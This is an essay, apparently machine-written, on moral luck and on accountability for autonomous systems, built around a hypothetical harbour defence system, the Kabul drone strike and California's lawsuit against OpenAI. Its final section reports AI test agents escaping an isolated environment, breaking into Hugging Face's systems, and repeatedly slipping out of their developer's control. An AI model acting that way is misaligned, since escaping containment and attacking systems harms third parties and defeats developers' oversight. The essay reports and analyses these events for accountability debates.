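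Nagel points out that people can say in advance how their verdict will depend on the result. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have been careless if the baby is safe and have done something awful if it is not. So the verdict is more than a reaction to shocking news. But people can apply a rule consistently and still be unfair, as a teacher would be if she announced in September that she would mark down every pupil whose bus was late, and then did so all year.

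Nagel also sets out the opposing view, that people should judge a choice by the probabilities at the time and ignore what happened afterwards. He has no solution that satisfies him. One difficulty is that luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, so discounting all luck might leave nothing to judge.

An inquiry only has to decide whether the boat hitting the rocks should count against Ben, which it can do without settling that larger problem. Ruth did everything that Ben did to contribute to the accident, so their decisions deserve the same verdict.

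### A choice that only success could justify

Williams's essay, also called *Moral Luck* and reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, has an example that seems to favour judging by results. A painter, loosely based on Gauguin, abandons people who need him so that he can live as an artist. He cares about them, and he cannot know whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success could justify his choice.

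No rule could have justified Gauguin's decision to leave his family beforehand. A rule that lets great artists leave is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are reasonably convinced of their greatness is no better, and Williams asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art to reach that conviction. If he turns out to lack the talent, he was wrong to go, but if an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him painting, he will never know whether he was right.

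Ben's decision to switch on the harbour system differs from Gauguin's in ways that Williams thinks important, although a moral gambit can look similar because the deployer also goes ahead and hopes. Gauguin's choice shapes the rest of his life, including the point of view from which he will look back on the choice. Ben's decision is much more like the ordinary decisions that people make repeatedly, where Williams thinks their regrets depend more on how well they deliberated than on one result.

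Gauguin also risks his own life's work, though his choice harms other people too. Williams mentions a trustee who looks after children's money and may not gamble with it, even if the children would get all the profit. Winning does not remove the objection. The fishing crews' safety is more like the children's money than like Gauguin's career. Even if Gauguin succeeded, the people he abandoned would not have to accept his justification.

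### Punishing only the unlucky

The law often punishes people according to results. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis imagines Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice. Dee hits and the state executes him for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They were equally wicked and equally dangerous. The difference in punishment doesn't help deter killing either, since a person who shoots to kill doesn't separately choose whether to hit.

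The best defence Lewis can find for this practice is that it is a disguised lottery. Suppose a court made every attempted murderer face the risk he imposed on his victim. A man who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying would draw one of ten straws, eight of them short, and be executed if he drew a short one.

Lewis then changes the procedure in steps that seem to make no difference to its justice. An official could draw the straw before the trial, or re-enact the shooting with a volunteer victim instead of straws. Finally, the court could let the original shooting serve as the draw, so that the shooter loses if the victim dies, which is roughly what courts already do. Seen this way, Dee is no guiltier than Dum, because both received the same punishment, a risk of death, and Dee lost the draw.

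Lewis thinks this is probably unjust but can't explain why. People accept lotteries as a fair way to assign burdens that can't be divided. Yet one man ends up dead and the other alive, even though they deserved the same.

Accepting a moral gambit might seem to make the punishment lottery fair. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a set of course notes on Lewis, points out that people who buy a lottery ticket and lose can't complain that the result is unfair. An officer who signs has, in a similar sense, accepted the risk of losing.

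But Lewis has considered whether criminals volunteer for the lottery by committing crimes whose penalty they know. If that were enough to make the lottery fair, no signature would be needed. Also, a lottery can only share out punishment that people already deserve. Lewis's criminals impose their risks "knowingly and wrongfully", whereas Ben acted knowingly but had good reasons. If a court drew lots among surgeons who had all operated properly, jailing the loser would be unjust even with equal odds, because none of them deserved punishment.

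The lottery fits better if both officers were at fault. Suppose Ruth and Ben had each switched the system on only to impress a visiting minister, and the port authority punished only Ben, after the accident. Lewis mentions in a footnote that, if the odds were even, a court could reverse the lottery and punish the attacker whose victim survives. The equivalent rule for harbours would dismiss Ruth because nobody was hurt and let Ben off because someone lost a leg. Hardly anyone would accept that rule, even with equal odds, so people who want to punish Ben more severely are probably not thinking of a lottery.

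A port authority can keep luck from determining the penalty by punishing both officers equally for the same bad decision. To do this, it has to review some decisions from winters when nothing went wrong.

### What Ben owes without being at fault

It would be strange if Ben felt no worse than Ruth. The blameless lorry driver in Kiener's argument for strict answerability comes from Williams, who was interested in how the driver feels after killing the child. The driver will feel what Williams calls "agent-regret", a regret about his own part in what happened, which a passenger beside him will not feel. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted their comfort too readily.

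Williams also has a test for whether a loss is only a matter of money. Suppose an insurer has already paid the victim, using premiums that someone else paid. If this would settle the person's unease, they regard the harm as a cost that someone had to bear. A payment for the skipper's engine might well settle Ben's unease about the boat, but it is hard to imagine a payment settling his unease about the deckhand's leg.

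Wolf (2001) explains in *The Moral of Moral Luck* how Ben can have more to do than Ruth without deserving more blame. Wolf compares two drivers who neglected their brakes equally, only one of whom killed a child. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame. But we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child said, truthfully, that he was no worse than the thousands of other people who neglect their brakes.

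This driver lacks what Wolf calls a virtue without a name, a willingness to take responsibility for the effects of one's actions beyond what one's fault requires. A guest with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke, even if it is unclear whether she was careless. If another guest who only saw the vase fall made the same offer, the host might be grateful but puzzled.

Wolf sees the virtue as partly a kind of generosity. It also involves accepting that people affect each other by accident as well as on purpose, and that someone who disowns every accident is detached from everyone else. Like other virtues, it can be taken too far. If Ben wanted to sell his house and give the deckhand the money, his friends should tell him how much of the accident was luck.

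Enoch (2011) argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that taking responsibility can be a duty. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they admit it, and nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves. Other cases, such as the behaviour of one's young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's actions, fall between these two. Enoch thinks people are not responsible in these cases until they take responsibility, but may have a duty to take it.

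This allows someone to reject moral luck and still expect more of Ben than of Ruth. Bad luck gave Ben a duty that Ruth does not have, but many duties arise from luck. A walker who happens to pass a drowning child has to help, though she is no worse a person than her neighbour who took another path.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) extends the idea to the people who build autonomous systems. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Goetze calls their connection to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement", because it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Engineers are entangled with a system because they chose its training data, decided what to reward and judged when it was ready. They should be prepared to apologise for the harm it does, offer compensation, explain what happened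 and change both the system and how they build such systems.

Goetze's earlier paper *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes accepting fault from taking on obligations and fulfilling them. An engineer can therefore promise to find the error, and then find it, without saying it was her fault.

Goetze also holds that a person has stronger reasons to take responsibility when the connection matters more to their identity. This seems the wrong measure for an accident at work. An engineer whose job is central to her identity and a colleague who cares little about his owe the deckhand the same if they did the same work. How much they contributed and what they can still fix are better guides.

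van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, argue that different kinds of responsibility require different amounts of control. Blame requires control over what happened. To ask someone for an explanation, it is enough to have a reasonable suspicion that they had control. If a man suddenly slaps a friend, the friend can fairly ask why, even if the answer turns out to be a seizure. Having a duty to help put things right may require no past control at all, only the ability to help now. So the deckhand can expect an explanation and help from Ben even if the inquiry finds that he did nothing wrong.

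Van de Poel and Sand think people can also reasonably take responsibility for something they do not yet control, if they can expect to gain control of it. Someone worried about traffic in her neighbourhood, for example, might organise her neighbours or run for the city council. But taking on such a responsibility brings a duty to try to gain that control. If Ben tells the crews he will make sure the system stops mistaking dark boats for attackers, he has to get the authority to keep it switched off until the manufacturer shows that a correction works. If he has no realistic chance of getting that authority, he should promise less.

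This kind of commitment is usually praiseworthy but optional. Van de Poel and Sand think it may become a duty when a problem is serious, when the person has a rare ability to deal with it, and when they are closely connected to it. All three apply to the manufacturer, which is the only party that can correct the software.

### Questions for the inquiry

The inquiry at Ben's harbour could take its questions in this order.

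1. **Was the decision justified on the evidence then available?** This includes what Ben knew and what he could reasonably have found out. It also includes the alternatives, such as patrol boats. Nothing that people learned only after the accident should count.
2. **Was his acceptance valid?** It must have been free and informed, and it must have covered this software, this part of the harbour and this night. If the director pressed him to sign, the inquiry should look at the director's conduct too.
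3. **What explanation and repair are due?** The crew should hear from the people who made each decision. They should also receive compensation and learn what will change.
4. **Is there any sanction left to justify?** A punishment needs a fault from the first question. Without one, Ben can lose only what he validly agreed to give up, such as a bonus.

Judging the decision comes first because the injury can easily influence every later judgment. This order applies only to judging, so the port authority should still pay the deckhand's hospital bills immediately, as it promised to do regardless of fault.

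An invalid acceptance doesn't excuse a bad decision or cancel the crew's claim to an explanation, because neither depends on a signature.

If the inquiry does find fault, Ben has further duties. Sliwa argues in *Taking Responsibility* that taking responsibility for a wrong means owning the duties it creates, which can include apologising, acknowledging the wrong and making amends. This differs from blaming oneself, because an officer could hate himself for what happened and still never visit the deckhand.

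Even if there was no fault, the port authority should be careful how it treats Ben. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* urges people to find better ways of responding, without blame, to someone who has faultlessly caused harm. It looks for help in restorative justice, in which the people involved in a harm discuss how to repair it. Such a meeting might suit Ben and the deckhand if both want it.

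| Decision and outcome | Verdict on the decision | What the crews can expect | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, no harm | Praise | Ordinary safety information | None |
| Good reasons, serious harm | The same praise | Explanation, apology, compensation and changes | None |
| To impress a minister, no harm | Blame | An admission that the officer put them at risk for no good reason | A penalty for the decision |
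| To impress a minister, serious harm | The same blame | The same admission, with an apology, compensation and changes | The same penalty for the decision |

A criminal court might still punish the last officer more severely than the one before. If Lewis's doubts are right, that difference is hard to defend.

### Hindsight after failure and success

Wolf gives several reasons why people judge harmful conduct more harshly than equally faulty conduct that did no harm. They are more likely to hear about the harmful conduct, and it makes them angrier. They also find it hard to say how risky an action was, so they are more likely to suspect a fault when someone gets hurt.

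The members of Ben's inquiry will know which sentence to look for in the trial report. Once someone has underlined the words "small, dark boats", it is hard to imagine anyone missing them. If Ruth skipped that page, though, her quiet winter will hide the mistake, and by spring she may think she is good at making such decisions.

One precaution is to give the reviewers both officers' files with the outcomes removed, and get their verdicts in writing before telling them what happened. Another, based on Nagel's point about advance verdicts, is for the director to write down before the winter begins how the port authority should judge the decision if the system injures someone. If the director writes in November that the decision would still have been reasonable, the port authority should require new evidence about the decision itself before concluding otherwise in March.

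The outcome is evidence about the system, so it shouldn't be ignored completely. On the earlier harbour figures, at least one wrong stop in a season is about sixteen times as likely at the pessimistic rate as at a rate of 1 in 10,000. This evidence doesn't make Ben's decision in November any worse, but it is a strong reason to reconsider using the system next winter. Ruth has the same reason because her harbour uses the same software. Similarly, when Wolf's lucky driver reads about the other driver's accident, he immediately makes an appointment to have his own brakes fixed.

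Praise needs the same care. Suppose Ruth's system stops a boat full of explosives, and the town wants to give her a medal. She deserves credit for a good decision, but so does Ben. If she had switched the system on only to impress the minister, people could be glad she did and still think it was a bad decision. Williams notes that people can also be pleased with the result of their own lucky mistakes and alarmed at how they chose. If harbours reward only the officers whose systems stop an attack, other officers will have a reason to leave their systems on when they should be off.

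Goetze thinks the designers can also take some credit, as parents can be proud of a well-behaved child, but worries that computing professionals will accept praise and avoid having to put things right. If the manufacturer advertises that its system stopped the attack at Ruth's harbour, it can hardly tell Ben's deckhand that the system acted on its own.

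## Holding people to the responsibility they accepted

An inquiry could judge Ben's case fairly, but his harbour might never hold one. The director who bought the system might prefer to call the accident bad luck and move on. Or the director might punish Ben harshly as a warning, and other officers on the coast would then leave the system off.

Chomanski, a philosopher who replied to Taddeo and Blanchard in 2023, thinks moral gambits could go wrong in both of these ways. He argues that responsibility means little unless a person who loses a gambit normally faces some consequence, such as a reprimand or a damaged reputation. He doubts that armies would impose such consequences, and fears that if they did, deployers would become too cautious. Taddeo and Blanchard recommend audits and a process for redress, but the institutions Chomanski distrusts would run both.

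### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an Islamic State attack on American troops. In September, amid wide press coverage, it admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. A high-level investigation found no violation of law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary agreed.

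Chomanski thinks this outcome is typical and attributes it to people's incentives. He quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that the military relied heavily on soldiers to report their own possible crimes. Commanders then decided whether a case went to trial, even if a trial might expose their own mistakes. (Congress has since given that decision to independent prosecutors for some serious crimes, including murder.) Outsiders can do little to correct this, because much of the information is secret and most voters know little about foreign operations. Reporters depend on officials for access, and in 2010 only ten covered the Pentagon full time.

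Chomanski infers that people who take moral gambits would seldom face blame, except after the worst mistakes, and would therefore use autonomous weapons too freely.

One strike cannot show how often armies excuse serious faults. This one did not involve an autonomous weapon, and nobody had accepted responsibility for it in advance. The lack of punishment doesn't prove that a guilty person escaped. If blame requires fault and nobody was at fault, the generals were right. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone was at fault, because the military was judging its own people. Chomanski doesn't say how many mistaken strikes involved a fault, in the view of independent investigators, or how many of those ended in discipline, and his claim can't be properly tested without those figures.

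The case also complicates his point about the press. Reporters' attention seems to have helped bring about the admission, but it did not lead to a penalty.

### Mistakes that nobody answers for

Some lawyers think a lack of accountability for mistakes is ordinary in war. Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that usually nobody has committed a crime if a reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or if a soldier fires at a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank. On this view, an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. Heller thinks it could be smaller, because machines may eventually misidentify fewer targets.

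Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but denies that anyone has to accept it. She suspects that people often use the word "mistake" to hide a failure many of them contributed to. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel excused. The analyst who underestimated the casualties blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the analyst's information. AI adds more people to this chain, such as those who label the training data. Bo also worries that courts will blame the nearest operator, as investigators of some air accidents have blamed the pilot.

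She expects criminal law to pay more attention to foreseeable risks and failures of supervision, but when she wrote, no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an AI-enabled targeting system.

In his reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) defends the comparison between machines and soldiers. If a machine's unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do, he sees no moral argument against using the machine. He thinks the state that wants the weapon has the burden of showing that the weapon would follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would in that particular kind of combat. This is a good answer about error rates, but it does not address Bo's argument about accountability.

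Holland Michel (2024) points out in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that how often a tool causes harm and whether anyone answers for it are separate questions. A tool can make harm rarer and also make it less likely that anyone will answer for the harm that remains.

Suppose soldiers would carry out 100 mistaken strikes in a war, and someone would properly answer for 20 of them. Machines would carry out 40, and someone would answer for 2. The number of unanswered strikes falls from 80 to 38, so the gap shrinks by Heller's measure. But a bereaved family's chance of getting an answer falls from one in five to one in twenty. Before the war began, civilians would sensibly prefer the machines. The army would still owe each of the 40 families an explanation, and the lower death toll would not excuse withholding it.

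People disagree about how much of this gap an army could avoid. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He compares a commander to a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when negligence causes her ship to collide. She loses her command anyway, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler wants developers to answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use a system, commanders for authorising it, and states for the rules.

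His claim goes too far if it includes blame, because careful people at every level can still have an accident. Even the captain he describes loses her command over a collision that involved negligence. But armies do choose whether to keep records and whether anyone has a duty to explain them. Holland Michel suggests making this choice early, by listing the ways the machine or its user might fail and asking who would answer for each failure.

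### Refusing for fear of blame

Chomanski also worries that if an army took this advice and reliably blamed anyone whose gambit went wrong, its officers would leave useful systems switched off. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the agency's critics, people blame it when a drug it approved kills patients, but hardly anyone blames it when patients die waiting for a drug it was slow to approve, even though the delays can kill more people.

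His example is human insulin made by gene splicing. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday, then persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign.

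Soldiers may be less cautious than drug regulators, so Chomanski also gives a military example. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed around 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica. United Nations peacekeepers at a nearby base did not intervene, arguably because their mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence. The UN later gave most of its missions a mandate to protect civilians, with lethal force if necessary. Twenty years after the massacre, the lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver found that peacekeepers still hardly ever used such force. One reason they gave was that peacekeepers fear penalties for acting rather than for failing to act.

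These cases make excessive caution plausible, but they are little evidence of how common it would be. The insulin story is one man's account of his own supervisor, and it ends with a quick approval. At Srebrenica, the mandate ruled out most uses of force. The later reluctance had several other causes, including poor information and governments' belief that using force was too risky. Chomanski doesn't claim that fear of blame was the main cause.

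His examples also conflict somewhat. An army that punished nobody after the Kabul strike gives its officers little reason to be too cautious. He avoids a contradiction by saying that officers might become too cautious if armies stopped being lenient. An army that protected generals but punished lieutenants could still have both problems, because its generals would order too many systems and its lieutenants would refuse to switch them on.

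Filler thinks refusal can also be wrong, because a commander who chooses a familiar method over a more discriminating one accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent.

### The officer's calculation at the harbour

On the earlier harbour figures, using the system cuts expected serious injuries from 2 a season to 1.15, with 1 from attacks and, at the pessimistic bound, 0.15 from wrong stops. But if the port authority blames officers only for injuries the system causes, the officer expects blame for 0.15 injuries a season with the system and none without it, and so refuses to use it.

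Leniency leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose another manufacturer sells a system that prevents as many injuries but makes ten times as many wrong stops. It causes 1.5 injuries a season, which brings the total to 2.5, so it should stay off. An officer who will never have to answer for anything has no personal reason to refuse it.

| What the officer answers for | Original system | System with ten times as many wrong stops |
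|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No reason to refuse | No reason to refuse |
| Only injuries the system causes | 0.15 if on, 0 if off: refuses | 1.5 if on, 0 if off: refuses |
| All injuries, from attacks or wrong stops | 1.15 if on, 2 if off: accepts | 2.5 if on, 2 if off: refuses |

Only an officer who answers for all the injuries makes the better choice about both systems, but the injuries a system causes and the injuries it would have prevented don't have to count equally. The officer will accept the original system as long as an injury it would have prevented counts more than 15% as much as an injury it causes, and will refuse the worse system even if the two kinds count equally.

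Victims of an attack are more visible than patients who die waiting for a drug. If explosive boats injured twenty people while the system was off, reporters would ask why. This should make officers less cautious than the FDA comparison suggests. But attacks are expected in only one season out of ten, so an officer who refuses will usually see no attack and hear no complaints.

### Correcting leniency and caution

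A port authority could require a written estimate of the harm of leaving the system off, alongside the harm of using it. This takes little effort, and it would have forced Miller's supervisor to estimate the harm of waiting. However, the estimate of injuries prevented is mostly guesswork, and a manufacturer that wants a sale has a reason to inflate it.

Such a record could also put pressure on the officer, who is supposed to be free to refuse without penalty but wouldn't be if a refusal went into their file as "0.85 extra injuries expected". The director should sign for the harm of not deploying instead, because the director decides whether the harbour has enough patrol boats, or a version of the system that waits for human approval, on nights when every officer declines.

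Independent investigation does more to reduce leniency. The investigator should come from outside the port and have the power to demand records and publish the findings. Armies can't publish everything, but they could use investigators who have security clearance and do not report to the commanders involved. Investigating only accidents would make officers more cautious about using the system, so some investigations should look at nights when an officer declined to use it.

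Having reviewers judge the decision file before they learn the outcome protects officers from hindsight, and would also make them less afraid to accept responsibility. Officers have to believe that this works, so the port authority should publish cases in which someone was hurt and the reviewers approved the decision. The precaution doesn't stop reviewers from protecting a colleague, and it is hard to use after a widely reported accident, although reviewers abroad might not recognise the file.

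Sharing responsibility with the people who set the policy reduces the burden on each officer and involves those with the most power to prevent a repetition. But it can leave everyone feeling excused, as in Hathaway and Khan's example, unless each person knows beforehand which decisions they will have to explain.

If a harbour could adopt only one of these remedies, independent investigation would probably be the best choice, because a port authority that runs its own inquiry can decide what goes into the file and whose decisions to leave out. But no study seems to have compared these remedies for autonomous systems, and the right choice may depend on whether an institution is too lenient or too harsh.

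### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California sued. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on this yet.

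OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both this and California's allegation could be true. OpenAI may have been unable to predict this particular attack, but it could have foreseen that agents skilled at hacking might escape a test and attack someone. That was reason enough to watch the agents more closely and check that the environment was isolated.

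California notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is fairly weak evidence, because a general warning about cyberattacks doesn't identify a fault in a particular test. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a more damaging report from the New York Times. Months before the attack, according to the report, two employees told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

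If that account is accurate, a court could well find ordinary negligence, for which OpenAI would be responsible without any moral gambit.

The words people use for the attack may affect what investigators look for. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue", because an investigation that focuses on the models' behaviour and neglects management's decisions could end up helping the company defend itself. They are right about the danger, but investigators also need to study how the agents behaved to work out which safeguards would have stopped them.

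OpenAI has done some of what answerability requires. It publicly acknowledged the attack, published technical and independent reports, and says it has strengthened its safeguards. A spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

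There seems to have been no agreement before the attack about who would explain what to whom. The closest thing is a set of concessions that the state obtained when OpenAI restructured. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". That phrase does not settle which records OpenAI must hand over after an accident, and the two sides now disagree about this. California accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A written term listing the records and a deadline, like the one in the harbour officer's agreement, would make a refusal much easier to prove, though it would not guarantee cooperation.

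The suit also shows how an outside authority can pursue an organisation without identifying the people responsible. It names two OpenAI entities and leaves room to add other defendants, but names no individual. A judge could order changes to OpenAI's testing without finding out who approved the July tests, which would not meet Taddeo and Blanchard's demand for responsible individuals.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 attacks. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would start at about $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but a court could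 count violations differently. California is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change the company's practices, which could cost OpenAI far more.

The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, and California is now using it against the company. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents carefully. Regulators could reduce this temptation by penalising concealment more heavily than an incident that a company reports promptly. A harbour could likewise make clear that an officer who hides a wrong stop will be in more trouble than one who reports it.
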